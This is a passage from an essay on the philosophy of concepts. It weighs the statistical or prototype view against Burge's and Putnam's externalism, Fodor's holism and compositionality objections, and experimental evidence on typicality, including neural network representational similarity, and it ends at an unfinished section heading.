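People seem to defer to experts more for some concepts than for others. Putnam thought there was no division of labour for "chair", meaning that ordinary speakers don't rely on experts to tell them what counts as one. Hampton found that people rated whales higher for typicality as fish than for membership in the category, and rated seahorses the other way round. People apparently rely on biologists to decide what is a fish, but judge typicality by resemblance. For furniture, ratings of membership and typicality rose together.

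In another study, Hampton and his colleagues described a building that had some features of a church and some of an art gallery. As they replaced features of the church with features of the gallery, people became steadily less likely to call the building a church and correspondingly more likely to call it a gallery. When the researchers mixed the features of two animals, people were reluctant to call the result by either name. So a statistical theorist might concede that the theory fails for natural kinds but maintain that it holds for buildings and furniture.

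Hampton himself proposes that concepts have three sources of validation, and that a concept can be right or wrong in a different way for each:

- The physical and social world, as experts investigate it, validates concepts such as MAMMAL. Someone who believes that snakes are slimy is wrong by this standard. Hampton notes that we can say either that she has the wrong concept of snakes or that she has the right concept and a false belief, and that Fodor, Kripke and Putnam would say the latter.
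- The usage of a community validates most everyday concepts, including those of games and furniture. People use even many biological and medical words loosely in conversation, without deferring to their technical meanings.
- A person's own experience validates private concepts, such as one for wines that share a taste she has noticed but never named.

This helps to explain why the examples of gold and arthritis are so much more persuasive than any about chairs, but it may not exempt everyday concepts from the argument. In a 1986 paper, Burge described a man who can recognize sofas but has come to believe that they are works of art or religious objects and that people don't sit on them. He is wrong about the most typical feature of sofas. Other people could correct him by appealing to common usage, but only if he had been thinking about sofas, which requires that he already have the concept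 SOFA. Private concepts may be safe from this kind of correction, but few people would defend the statistical view just to apply it to them.

### Having a concept and understanding it

Some philosophers reply that the argument rests on a confusion between two ways of having a concept. Siebel (2005), in *A puzzle about concept possession*, begins with the principle that nobody can believe or want something without having the concepts involved. The principle is nearly trivial, but it makes many theories of concepts look too demanding, since very poorly informed people also have beliefs and wants. Siebel argues that "having the concept of arthritis" is ambiguous. In an undemanding sense, it means whatever the principle requires. In a stronger sense, which Siebel thinks is the one the demanding theories concern, it means having an adequate conception of arthritis, or knowing what arthritis is.

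Bealer (1998), in *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession*, similarly distinguishes having a concept nominally from having it fully. A person has a concept nominally if she has beliefs, desires or other attitudes whose content includes it. She has it fully if she also understands it correctly and completely. Burge's patient has ARTHRITIS only nominally because he misunderstands it. Someone who doesn't know whether a contract has to be in writing has CONTRACT only nominally because his understanding is incomplete.

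On this approach, the statistical theorist can agree that Putnam had ELM and Burge's patient had ARTHRITIS, but add that neither had the concept fully. This gives up the original thesis. If having a concept is being able to think thoughts that contain it, then the theory was supposed to explain nominal possession, which turns out not to require knowledge of typical features.

Thinking a particular thought doesn't seem to come in degrees. Burge's patient feared that he had arthritis in his thigh, and neither the fear nor what he feared was partial. This seems to count against treating possession as a single thing that comes in degrees, so that someone who knows half the reliable features of birds has half of the concept BIRD. Bealer does allow that people may achieve full possession to a greater or lesser extent.

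*Partial Understanding and Concept Possession* (Verdejo and de Donato Rodríguez, 2015) raises a dilemma for anyone who identifies a concept by what it takes to have it. If the conditions for having the concept include people who only partly understand it, they no longer identify the concept, but if they exclude these people, the theory leaves out too many thinkers. Putnam's example of elms and beeches illustrates both problems. If knowing that elms are deciduous trees is enough for having ELM, the same knowledge about beeches is enough for having BEECH, and these requirements don't distinguish the two concepts. If a person must also know how elms differ from beeches, the theory doesn't account for the thoughts about elms of people who don't know the difference, including Putnam and most others.

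A defender might conclude that the two sides mean different things by "having a concept". Margolis and Laurence consider a similar suggestion about the word "concept" and warn that giving each side its own term could make almost any dispute look merely verbal. Distinguishing the two senses is useful here, but whether the statistical view is true of each sense remains a real question. The view could be false about what it takes to think about birds and still be true about what it takes to understand the concept BIRD.

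Bealer's own account of full possession gives little support even to that. Suppose a student's understanding of POLYGON is complete except that she has yet to consider whether triangles and rectangles are polygons. Bealer first proposes that she fully has the concept if and only if she would find it intuitively possible for a triangle or a rectangle to be a polygon exactly when it is possible. He later refines the condition to concern where her intuitions could eventually settle if she had enough intelligence and the right concepts. Both versions are about what could be a polygon, so a student could meet either one without knowing that most of the polygons people come across have four sides.

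## Which beliefs count, and can two people share them?

Few people would expect a student to know how many sides most polygons have before saying she has the concept POLYGON. But anyone who thinks that having a concept consists partly in having beliefs must say which beliefs. Fodor sees only two possible answers, all of them or some of them, and argues in *Having Concepts* that neither can be right.

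### All of them, or only some

Holism is the view that everything a person believes about birds helps to make her concept BIRD the one it is. On this view, if a woman thinks her parrot understands French and her husband doesn't, that one difference gives them different concepts of birds, so they aren't really disagreeing about the parrot. Her beliefs about birds also change all the time, so she doesn't keep the same concept from one minute to the next.

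Fodor adds that the simplest reasoning would fail. Suppose someone believes that if a bird is carrying twigs, it is nesting. She sees a bird carrying twigs and concludes that it is nesting. Her conclusion is a new belief about a bird, so the concept BIRD in it is no longer the one in her premises.

Keil and Wilson (2000), in *The Concept Concept*, suggest that concepts are partly protected from holism because beliefs come in clusters. Beliefs about how solid objects move are closely connected to one another but only loosely to beliefs about minds. People can even keep contradictory beliefs apart for decades. Many adults think the seasons depend on the earth's distance from the sun, although they know that Australia has winter during the British summer. A new belief about the moon might therefore not change BIRD. But two pigeon keepers can disagree about many beliefs in the bird cluster, so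 clustering reduces the problem without removing it.

The alternative, which Fodor calls molecularism, is that only some beliefs count. It needs a principle for choosing them. The obvious one is to choose the beliefs that are true by meaning alone, such as that bachelors are unmarried. Quine asked how anyone could tell which truths these are. Fodor agrees that nobody can, but he thinks they might still differ from other truths in a way we can't detect. He objects instead that nobody has explained what would make a statement true by meaning.

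One explanation of why "bachelors are unmarried" is true by meaning is that the concept UNMARRIED is part of the concept BACHELOR. Fodor replies that the only reason to believe this is the conviction that the sentence is true by meaning, which is what the explanation was supposed to account for. Another explanation is that such truths are conventions. But it is unclear who could have stipulated anything about a concept, as opposed to a word, or how. And "copper is a metal" seems to be true partly because copper is a metal, whatever anyone has stipulated.

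In 1962 Putnam made the more modest proposal that a truth holds by meaning only when a concept has a single test for what falls under it. The only way to tell whether a man is a bachelor is to find out whether he is unmarried, but people can recognise water by its look, its taste, the tap it came from or the label on the bottle. The proposal explains why "bachelors are unmarried" seems a better candidate for truth by meaning than "dogs are animals". Fodor objects that we can't count the tests without knowing which descriptions of them mean the same. For example, "unmarried man" and "not married man" are one test if they are synonyms and two if they aren't. Even if we could count the tests, the proposal wouldn't help with BIRD, because there are many ways to recognise a bird.

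Davidson's view doesn't fit neatly into either of Fodor's categories. He required a good number of true beliefs about trees but no particular ones, so he didn't need a principle for picking out the essential beliefs. But he would still have needed to explain how many are enough, and why two people who meet the standard with quite different beliefs have the same concept.

### Choosing beliefs by how reliable they are

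The statistical theory seems to avoid this problem. On this theory, the belief that birds fly counts because a bird is very likely to fly, and we can establish that by watching birds, without asking what is true by meaning. Fodor grants that this is an advantage, remarking in his 1998 book that if there were something philosophically wrong with statistical reliability, everybody would be in trouble.

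However, reliability comes in degrees. In the earlier invented example, every bird had feathers, 90% of birds flew and 50% sang. If a feature must belong to at least 95% of birds to be part of BIRD, flying is excluded. A cut-off of 85% includes flying, and one of 45% also includes singing. Nothing about birds makes one of these cut-offs better than the others. Making the exact percentages part of the concept would remove the need for a cut-off, but hardly any two people would then agree on all of them.

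A rough cut-off is easier to share. Most people would agree that more than half of birds fly, whether they put the figure at 80% or 95%. But they would often disagree about features near the cut-off. Suppose five features each belong to about half of all birds, and people judge from the birds they have seen. Two people would then have roughly an even chance of agreeing on each feature. If the features are independent, they would agree on all five about one time in 32.

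People also meet different birds. A child who grows up on an island full of penguins may reasonably conclude that most birds can't fly. If the relevant features are those of the world's birds, she is wrong about one of them, and a strict version of the theory implies that she doesn't have the concept BIRD. If they are the features of the birds she has met, she has a concept, but not the one children elsewhere have. The world's statistics are the same for everyone, but they are harder for people to know than the statistics of their own experience, which vary from person to person.

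Some statistically reliable features are ones that people regard as irrelevant. Keil and Wilson point out that nearly every tyre they have seen is black, but even young children don't think a tyre has to be. They have also seen dogs without four legs, yet they consider having four legs central to DOG. They propose selecting features by how much they matter causally. A red video cassette would still work, while one with a strange shape might not. This fits people's judgements better than frequency does, but Keil and Wilson admit that causal importance is also a matter of degree, since whether a metal cassette works may depend on the metal. The theory would still need a cut-off, and people differ in how much they know about causes.

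### Mrs T

A theorist might reply that many ordinary distinctions are vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from other men, but some men are clearly bald. Similarly, a person might need enough beliefs about birds to have the concept BIRD, even if no exact number is required.

The philosopher Stephen Stich describes a woman who lost almost every relevant belief. In the chapter *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* of his 1983 book on folk psychology, he recalls Mrs T, who worked for his family when he was a child. The assassination of President McKinley in 1901 had shocked her when she was young, and in her sixties she still liked to explain its effect on the politics of the day. In her seventies she began to lose her memory. She forgot how the Senate differed from the House of Representatives, then what a president did, then who George Washington was. A few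 weeks before her death she could still answer that McKinley had been assassinated, but she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or what dying was.

Stich asked people whether Mrs T still believed that McKinley had been assassinated, and nearly all said no. He uses the case against theories that identify a belief by what it would do in combination with other beliefs. Suppose beliefs are sentences stored in the brain, and Mrs T's illness erased most of hers but not the one about McKinley. That sentence would still have worked as it always had if someone had restored the others. These theories therefore imply that she kept the belief.

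The case supports the idea that a person needs some related beliefs to have a concept, but it gives no special support to the statistical view. Mrs T had forgotten what assassinations typically involve, but she had also forgotten that the victim dies, which is true of every assassination. Stich's question was also about a belief rather than a concept. Perhaps she had lost the concept ASSASSINATION, or was repeating a remembered sentence without thinking anything.

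An atomist could say that Mrs T kept the concept as long as something still connected her symbol with assassinations, such as a willingness to rely on what other people know. This is plausible for the woman who forgets everything about neutrons except the word, since she can still ask a physicist what they are. But Mrs T had lost much more. She no longer knew what dying was, so she probably could not have understood an explanation of what an assassination is.

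Her decline also shows why it is hard to say when someone loses a concept. She presumably still had ASSASSINATION when she had forgotten only who won the last Senate race, and there was no obvious day on which she lost it. This is awkward for a theory with a strict list of required beliefs, but less so for Davidson, who could accept a long period with no clear answer about whether she had the concept.

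Stich thinks our judgements are less firm when people have more beliefs left. His eight-year-old son could say that E = mc², but Stich was inclined to think that the boy's belief was very different from a physicist's. He also imagines future scientists who agree with us that the airship Hindenburg exploded because it was full of hydrogen, but have a very different theory of hydrogen. Most people without a philosophical theory to defend would say something like "yes and no" if asked whether these scientists share our belief. Such answers suggest that sharing a concept might be a matter of degree.

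### How far people agree

If nearly everyone had the same beliefs about what birds are like, the problem of sharing would matter less in practice. The evidence on whether they do is mixed, partly because different experiments measure different kinds of agreement.

*Natural categories*, the study by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg in which students disagreed about bookends, had people judge the same items in two sessions. According to *Nature of Categories*, people reversed their judgements about borderline items up to 22% of the time. If a person's concept FURNITURE depended on exactly which things she would call furniture, her concept would often have changed between sessions.

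A less drastic explanation is that people compare a thing with a prototype and count it as a member if its similarity passes a threshold. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed the same data and found that people were more likely to call something a member the more typical it was, much as one would expect if this were right. There were some systematic exceptions, partly because appearance affected judgements of typicality more than judgements of membership. With such a threshold, two people could have the same beliefs about furniture and still disagree about bookends because one sets it lower, and the same person could set it differently on different days.

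Other disagreements seem to concern which features matter. In an experiment Hampton reports, people read about an animal whose parents were both zebras but which looked and behaved just like a horse after a special diet. Only a third said that it was really a zebra. Everyone had read the same description, so they must have differed either in how much weight they gave to parentage or in what they thought a diet could do.

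Barsalou made the strongest case that typicality is unstable. Scott (2003), in *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability*, explains that Barsalou compared every possible pair of people in each of 20 groups. The average correlation between two people's ratings ranged from 0.30 to 0.60, depending on the group. Rosch had reported much higher agreement, but she had compared the average ratings of groups. If two people's ratings correlate at r on average, the averages of two groups of n people correlate at about

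n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

With r = 0.45, which is in the middle of Barsalou's range, we get the following figures:

| People in each group | Correlation between the averages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.98 |

Individual differences cancel out in large groups, so the averages of two groups can agree almost perfectly even if their members don't. Rosch's averages are good evidence about what a population finds typical, but the statistical view is about what individuals know, and the averages are poor evidence that any two people have the same prototype.

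Barsalou also found that the ratings changed with people's point of view: American students rated robins and sparrows as typical birds from an American point of view, and swans and peacocks as typical from a Chinese one. Scott replies that the students may have been rating a different concept, BIRD FROM A CHINESE POINT OF VIEW, put together for the task. As Machery also stresses, a person's ratings are much closer to her own earlier ratings than to other people's. Barsalou found that a person's ratings changed little for very typical and very atypical items. This is good evidence that individuals have fairly stable information about birds, but it doesn't show that they all have the same information.

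Agreement is lower still when people have to produce the features themselves. Scott cites experiments by Francis Bellezza in which people listed properties of things on two occasions a week apart. Overlap, measured as a correlation, was about 0.50 for the same person and 0.20 for different people. But someone who leaves feathers off her list of the properties of birds hasn't forgotten that birds have feathers. Lists measure what comes to mind, and moods and recent events affect them, so people can share knowledge of reliable features and still list different ones.

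In a larger experiment on similarity, reported in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,799 people online and asked half of them about animals, for instance whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Each person answered 36 such questions about one animal twice, and gave the same answer 88% of the time. The researchers then used a statistical model to group people with similar answers, allowing for inconsistent answers and preferring fewer groups. They estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning. People also overestimated how many others would agree with them.

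Marti and colleagues report that people agree 50% of the time on average, with a range from 33% to 62% for different words, and conclude that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. These figures can't be simple rates of agreement, because if a proportion p of people choose one of two answers, two people picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than 50%. The estimate of ten to thirty variants is therefore more informative, though it concerns judgements of similarity. Two people may know the same facts about finches and penguins but disagree about which facts make animals alike.

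Fodor could have used such findings against the statistical view, but he mostly didn't. In 1998 he said that people know and agree about prototypes, and he found Barsalou's arguments for instability largely unconvincing. He added that if Barsalou was right, this would count against the statistical view, since people couldn't share unstable prototypes. His main objection was that prototypes don't combine as concepts do. Agreement about prototypes wouldn't prove the statistical view, because a belief can be universal without being necessary for having the concept. Everyone who has the concept SUN may believe that the sun is hot, but it doesn't follow that they must believe this to think about the sun.

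### Are similar concepts enough?

Many philosophers and psychologists respond that people don't need exactly the same concept. If your beliefs about water are similar enough to mine, we will both look for water when we are thirsty, and a psychologist can make the same prediction about both of us.

Fodor thinks this only postpones the problem. Suppose two people agree that George Washington was the first American president and cut down a cherry tree, but only one of them thinks he wore false teeth. Their concepts of Washington are similar because they share most of their beliefs about him. But if they really share the belief about the cherry tree, they must have some of the same concepts, such as CHERRY TREE. If instead their beliefs about the cherry tree are merely similar, we need to explain what makes those beliefs similar, which raises the same problem again.

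Assigning probabilities to beliefs doesn't remove the difficulty. One person may be 98% sure that presidents command the armed forces and another 95% sure. Their beliefs are similar because they are about the same proposition. Likewise, two lists of features for CAT overlap only if "has a tail" is the same feature in both.

The argument shows that if similarity means overlap, people must share something exactly, but not that they must share every concept exactly. A belief-based theorist could hold that people share a small stock of basic concepts exactly and have only similar versions of the rest. She would then need an account of the basic concepts that differs from her account of BIRD.

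The philosopher Paul Churchland defended the idea that people can have similar concepts, without relying on shared beliefs. He regarded concepts as positions in a many-dimensional space, such as the space of possible patterns of activity in a neural network. A network consists of simple connected units, and if we treat each unit's activity as a coordinate, the pattern each input produces is a point in the space. Fodor and his colleague Ernest Lepore objected that we can compare positions only if the spaces have the same dimensions. For example, we can compare how much of a crook two people think Richard Nixon was only if both have a dimension for crookedness. Two brains, or two networks, may have no dimensions in common.

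Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered this objection in *Content and cluster analysis* (2000). They proposed comparing the distances between points within each space, instead of comparing the points themselves. Here is an invented example with two networks, one with two units and one with three:

| Bird | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Duck | (3, 0) | (1, 4, 1) |
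| Penguin | (3, 4) | (1, 4, 5) |

The two networks' coordinates have nothing in common, but in both the distance from robin to duck is 3, from duck to penguin 4 and from robin to penguin 5. With more items, we can list the distances between all the pairs in each network and calculate how closely the two lists correlate. Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to classify the same colours from different numerical codes and found that the distances still matched closely.

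This answers the objection that similarity requires shared dimensions. But to use the method, researchers have to know which point in one network corresponds to which point in the other. They usually know this because they have shown both networks the same thing, so they are matching the points by what caused them, much as an atomist would match two people's concepts. The distances alone don't determine what the points represent, since distances of 3, 4 and 5 could also be the miles between three towns.

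### Networks trained separately

With thousands of items, a pattern of distances may be irregular enough to fit another pattern in only one way. Rishi Jha and colleagues tested something close to this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents a piece of text. Jha and colleagues trained a system to translate one model's embeddings into another's, without information about which embeddings stood for the same text. For some pairs of models, the translations came very close to what the second model would have produced. So the patterns in separately trained models can be similar enough for a program to match them up without any matched examples.

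These models had all learned from human writing, much of it probably the same or similar. Their agreement may resemble that of people who grew up in one community and read the same books. Agreement between models trained on images and models trained on text is harder to explain this way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, reported that such models agree to some extent, and more so as they improve. It proposed that the models are converging on a single picture of the world.

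In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that common measures of similarity tend to give larger networks higher scores, even without a real match. To correct for this, they compared each score with the scores they got after shuffling the items. Most of the apparent agreement in the overall pattern then disappeared. The networks still matched on which items are close neighbours, but not on how far apart those items are. For example, two networks might both place robins next to sparrows but differ on whether a robin is further from a penguin or from a bat.

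This isn't enough to support Churchland's reply if a concept is a position in the whole space. It may be enough if a concept depends mainly on its nearest neighbours, but a theorist would then have to explain why the other distances don't count, which is another form of the question of which beliefs count. The results are also about how networks represent things, and a further argument is needed to show that a network with such a pattern has concepts.

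Any measure of similarity needs a threshold for how much is enough. Suppose two people count as sharing BIRD if their estimates of how many birds fly differ by no more than ten percentage points. Ann says 95%, Ben says 87% and Carl says 79%. Ann shares the concept with Ben, and Ben shares it with Carl, but Ann doesn't share it with Carl. So sharing in this sense can't mean having the same concept, or Ann would share it with Carl too. This may not matter to a psychologist predicting how the three will behave around birds. But Ann and Carl also seem to disagree about how many birds fly, and they can do so only if they are both talking about birds. A defender of similarity can say that their concepts refer to the same animals despite their different estimates, but must then explain why by something other than how close the estimates are.

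## Do statistical features combine as thoughts do?

Fodor's main objection to the statistical view is that statistical knowledge doesn't combine in the way that thoughts do. He calls this "as certain as anything ever gets in cognitive science", and it is his main reason for thinking that concepts have no structure. He would therefore reject the statistical view even if everyone agreed exactly about how many birds fly.

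### Why thoughts seem to have parts

People can think far more thoughts than they could learn one at a time, an ability philosophers call productivity. Someone with 1,000 concepts like BROWN and 1,000 like COW can form a million combinations like BROWN COW, and a billion if she puts two concepts like BROWN in front. She can also think about the dog that chased the cat that chased the bird, and can keep adding animals, limited only by her memory and patience.

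The usual explanation is compositionality. A thinker has a limited stock of concepts and some rules for combining them, which together determine the content of every combination. Compositionality also explains systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think that the cat is chasing the bird can also think that the bird is chasing the cat. The same thinker may still be unable to think that the dog is chasing the bird, if she has no concept of dogs.

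Fodor admits that one could resist the argument from productivity, because nobody actually thinks infinitely many thoughts, and the claim that people could assumes unlimited memory. Systematicity is harder to dismiss, because even a creature with a dozen concepts could have it. But Fodor is most impressed by how common compositionality is. We can use the words "the brown cow" to pick out a cow we have never seen and can't name, because "brown" contributes brown and "cow" contributes cow. Names work differently, so "iron" in "the Iron Duke" doesn't imply that the duke was made of iron.

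Compositionality requires that a concept contribute its content to every combination it belongs to, and that a combination get all its content from its parts and their arrangement. Otherwise someone who had BROWN and COW might have to learn something more before she could think about brown cows. Idioms are exceptions, since the meaning of "kick the bucket" doesn't come from the meanings of its words, but a language can have only a limited number of them.

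### Bagels, goldfish and bluebirds

Fodor's argument against the statistical view has four premises:

1. The content of a complex concept depends only on the contents of its parts and how they are combined.
2. On the statistical view, the content of a concept is its prototype.
3. This applies to complex concepts, such as PET FISH, as well as to simple ones.
4. The prototype of a complex concept, if it has one at all, doesn't depend only on the prototypes of its parts.

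If all four are true, the statistical view is false. Fodor supports the last premise with examples, starting with NOT A CAT. CAT has a prototype, and NOT A CAT clearly applies to everything that isn't a cat. A bagel is a good example of a non-cat. If the bagel were the prototype, anything very unlike a cat would have to be very like a bagel, but a Tuesday is unlike both. Non-cats also seem to have nothing in common except that they aren't cats.

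A defender could answer that not purring is a reliable feature of non-cats. Not being a giraffe is also reliable, but she could exclude it because it is no more common among non-cats than among cats. Some evidence even suggests that negative concepts have typical examples. Fodor mentions Barsalou's observation that a chair is a better example of a non-bird than a butterfly is. He replies that other logical combinations lack typical examples, and doubts that CHAIR OR BUTTERFLY has one.

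PET FISH has a prototype, but apparently not one derived from the prototypes of PET and FISH. A goldfish is a poor example of a pet compared with a dog, and a poor example of a fish compared with a trout, but it is an excellent example of a pet fish. The phrase isn't an idiom, because something is a pet fish if and only if it is both a pet and a fish.

Psychologists know this as the guppy problem, after the fish that Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith used as their example in 1981. *Typicality and Compositionality* (Hampton and Jönsson, 2012) points out that later research found the effect in many other things, but not in guppies. A simple rule for calculating how typical a goldfish is as a pet fish would take the lower of its typicality as a pet and its typicality as a fish. If a goldfish scored 0.5 as a pet and 0.6 as a fish, the rule would give it 0.5 as a pet fish, which is much too low.

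Osherson and Smith also gave an example that rules out every formula of this kind. A shape halfway between a circle and a square is as good a circle as it is a square, but it is a much better round square than a round circle. Any such formula would combine the shape's score for ROUND with its score for CIRCLE or SQUARE. Since the shape scores equally for CIRCLE and SQUARE, the formula would have to rate it as equally good a round square and a round circle.

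Treating concepts as abilities to recognise things, rather than as beliefs about them, may not make the statistical view safer. In *Having Concepts*, Fodor argues that these abilities don't combine either. Nobody can recognise every bird in any conditions, so having the concept could only require recognising good examples in good conditions. Fodor invents a species called the Night-Flying Bluebird, which sings a distinctive song after dark. Blue things are easiest to recognise in daylight, but this bird is easiest to recognise at night, by its song. Someone could be very good at recognising blue things, birds and things that fly at night, and be able to think about a night-flying bluebird, yet have no idea how to recognise one.

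### The same parts in two worlds

The problem is general, because how common a feature is among pets and among fish doesn't determine how common it is among pet fish. Imagine two worlds, each with 1,000 pets and 1,000 fish, where 50 animals are both. In both worlds, 5% of pets and 5% of fish live in bowls. In the first world all the pet fish live in bowls, and in the second none of them do.

| Animals that live in bowls | First world | Second world |
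|---|---|---|
| Pet fish | 50 | 0 |
| Other pets, such as newts | 0 | 50 |
| Other fish, such as those in laboratories | 0 | 50 |
| Other animals, such as wild snails in laboratories | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The two worlds have the same statistics for pets and the same statistics for fish. The cue validities are also equal, since in both worlds half of the animals in bowls are pets and half are fish. But the probability that a pet fish lives in a bowl is 1 in the first world and 0 in the second. So someone could know exactly how common bowls are among pets and among fish and still be unable to work out how common they are among pet fish.

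A feature that nearly all fish have is not safe either. The exceptions might all be pets, which gives us a limit:

P(lacks the feature | pet fish) ≤ P(lacks the feature | fish) / P(pet | fish)

In both worlds 5% of fish are pets. If 1% of fish lack a feature, up to 20% of pet fish might lack it. If 5% of fish lack it, every pet fish might lack it. Unless every fish has the feature, we can't be sure from the statistics for fish alone that all pet fish have it.

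This agrees with Fodor's explanation of why prototypes don't combine. Whatever is true of all cows is true of brown cows. But brown cows might also have features of their own, such as being unusually bad-tempered, that nobody could work out from BROWN and COW. If the content of BROWN COW included such facts, that content wouldn't come from BROWN and COW alone. Fodor concludes that only the inferences that define a concept combine properly. This would support the definition theory, except that he thinks there are hardly any definitions.

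The arithmetic proves only that the statistics of the parts don't determine the statistics of the whole. For this to count against the statistical view, a person must also be able to have the concept of the whole without knowing those statistics, which is very plausible. Someone who has never heard of anyone keeping fish at home can understand the words "pet fish" and wonder where such animals live. If having the concept PET FISH consisted in knowing what pet fish are reliably like, she would have to know the answer, or at least several similar facts about pet fish, before she could ask.

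### Repainting the apple

Several psychologists have tried to explain how people could build the prototype of a complex concept from the prototypes of its parts. In 1984 Smith and Osherson proposed a method now called selective modification. They treat a prototype as a list of features under headings such as colour, shape and taste, each with a weight. To form PURPLE APPLE, we start with the prototype of an apple, replace red with purple, give colour more weight, and leave everything else unchanged.

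In this invented example, we double the weight of colour and then reduce all the weights in proportion so that they add up to 1 again.

| Heading | APPLE | PURPLE APPLE |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | red, 0.25 | purple, 0.40 |
| Shape | round, 0.35 | round, 0.28 |
| Taste | sweet, 0.25 | sweet, 0.20 |
| Size | fits in the hand, 0.15 | fits in the hand, 0.12 |

A round, sweet, purple apple of ordinary size scores 1 as a purple apple, but an ordinary red apple scores 0.60, more than the 0.40 for a purple apple that is lopsided, sour and enormous. Fodor objects that purple apples must be purple, not just very likely to be, so colour would need an infinite weight. Yet if purple counted for even 0.70 instead of 0.40, a purple curtain would score higher than the red apple, as would the odd purple apple.

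According to Fodor, being purple matters so much to PURPLE APPLE because of the concept's logical form, which makes it apply to things that are both purple and apples. A list of weighted features has no logical form. "Purple apples are purple" seems to be a different kind of truth from "apples are red", though one could treat it as an extremely reliable statistical generalisation.

Smith and Osherson have a partial defence. Their method was meant to predict how typical things are, and they came to think that logical rules determine, separately from typicality, what falls under a concept. But anyone who accepts this defence can no longer say that the prototype determines what PURPLE APPLE applies to.

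Even as an account of typicality, the method has trouble when features depend on each other. If the prototype of a nurse is female, we can't get the prototype of a male nurse just by changing the sex, because other features would change too. The philosopher Guillermo Del Pinal gives the example of a neon-green carrot in *Prototypes as Compositional Components of Concepts*. Most of us would suspect that the carrot was poisonous, not just unusually coloured, though plenty of neon-green sweets are safe to eat.

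Psychologists call features like this emergent, because they belong to the combination and not to either part. Del Pinal describes a study by Johnson and Keil, who asked people to list features of things they had probably never come across, such as arctic bicycles and hospital bicycles. Other people listed features of the Arctic, of hospitals and of bicycles. Most of the features considered typical of the combinations were emergent, such as spiked tyres on arctic bicycles, and meters and dials on hospital bicycles. People can't have been remembering arctic bicycles, so they must have worked out what one would need.

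### Stripes on apples

In 1995 the philosopher Hans Kamp and the linguist Barbara Partee suggested adjusting the standard by which we judge a feature, a move Fodor calls recalibration. A striped apple is a poor example of a striped thing compared with a zebra. But it may be as striped as an apple can be, so we should judge its stripes against those of other apples.

A simple method is to rescale the scores. Suppose zebras score 1 for stripes and apples score between 0 and 0.4. If we divide each apple's score by 0.4, an apple that scored 0.4 now scores 1, and one that scored 0.3 now scores 0.75. This explains how something can be a very good striped apple without being very striped.

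The first of Fodor's two objections is that the information needed for recalibrating comes from the world. If people happen to paint fire engines an odd shade of red, we have to know this to judge whether a particular fire engine is a typical red for a fire engine. According to Fodor, we can't learn this from the concepts RED and FIRE ENGINE. But a prototype theorist needn't accept this, because on her view the usual colour of fire engines may well be part of the concept FIRE ENGINE. Denying this from the start would assume that the statistical view is false.

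The better objection is that before we can recalibrate stripes to apples, we have to know that STRIPED APPLE applies to things that are striped and are apples. So we must already understand how the concept gets its content from its parts. Recalibration may explain how we judge typicality, but it can't explain how we can think about striped apples.

Kamp and Partee thought that a richer theory of how concepts combine might eventually include prototypes alongside other properties. Fodor and Lepore (1996) reply in *The red herring and the pet fish* that the difficulties in combining prototypes arise with even the most trivial combinations, not just exotic ones.

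### Merging two prototypes

Hampton's method takes both concepts apart and builds a new prototype from all their features. Jönsson and Hampton (2007), in *On prototypes as defaults*, describe six steps:

1. Put the features of both concepts together.
2. Keep any feature that is necessary for either one, such as having gills.
3. Give every other feature the average of its weights in the two concepts, counting it as zero where it is absent.
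4. Drop features whose weight is now low.
5. Use general knowledge to remove features that conflict, and to add others that make the result more coherent.
6. Add features from any remembered examples.

The next table applies these steps to PET FISH, with invented weights. We drop features that average less than 0.3.

| Feature | PET | FISH | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has gills | 0 | necessary | – | kept as necessary |
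| Lives in someone's home | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | kept |
| Is cuddly | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | removed, because it conflicts with living in water |
| Lives in the sea | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 | removed, because it conflicts with living in someone's home |
| Is good to eat | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | dropped |
| Lives in a bowl | 0 | 0 | 0 | added from memories of goldfish |

The result resembles a goldfish much more than a dog or a trout. Hampton also found such changes when he asked people to describe combinations. Their descriptions of pets that are birds left out being cuddly, a feature of pets, and flying south in winter, a feature of birds, but added living in cages and talking.

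Hampton's best evidence is that people often combine concepts in ways that break the rules of logic. Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, reports an experiment in which 36 people judged whether each of 43 activities was a sport, and whether it was a game. Four weeks later they judged which were "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". Logically, an activity should belong to the combination only if it belongs to both categories. But people included 25% of the games they had said weren't sports and 54% of the sports they had said weren't games. They excluded only 11% of the activities they had put in both categories, so they weren't simply changing their minds at random.

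Merged prototypes would explain how people can judge that an activity is a sport which is a game, but not that it is a sport. Suppose a sport needs two of three features typical of sports, a game needs two of three features typical of games, and a sport which is a game needs four of the six combined. An activity with all three game features and one sport feature isn't a sport, but it has enough features to count as a sport which is a game. In another study, people watched a video of a man who was plainly smoking and arguably walking. All agreed that he was smoking, 39% that he was walking, and 70% that he was smoking and walking.

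Fodor's complaint about recalibration also applies to Hampton's method. The method's last two steps bring in general knowledge and remembered examples, neither of which comes from the two concepts. Without those steps, the method would not produce the goldfish in its bowl. Jönsson and Hampton agree that prototypes aren't compositional in Fodor's sense.

It is also unclear how much we can learn about the content of concepts from these errors. Someone who denies that chess is a sport but calls it "a sport which is a game" has contradicted herself. Like the adults who called 798 odd, she may be judging by resemblance and getting the answer wrong. Hampton would reply that a theory of what words mean has to fit what ordinary speakers say. This reply is more persuasive for "sport", which has no agreed definition, than for "odd number". But even for "sport", we need the logical rule to see that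 her answers conflict.

### Solitary penguins

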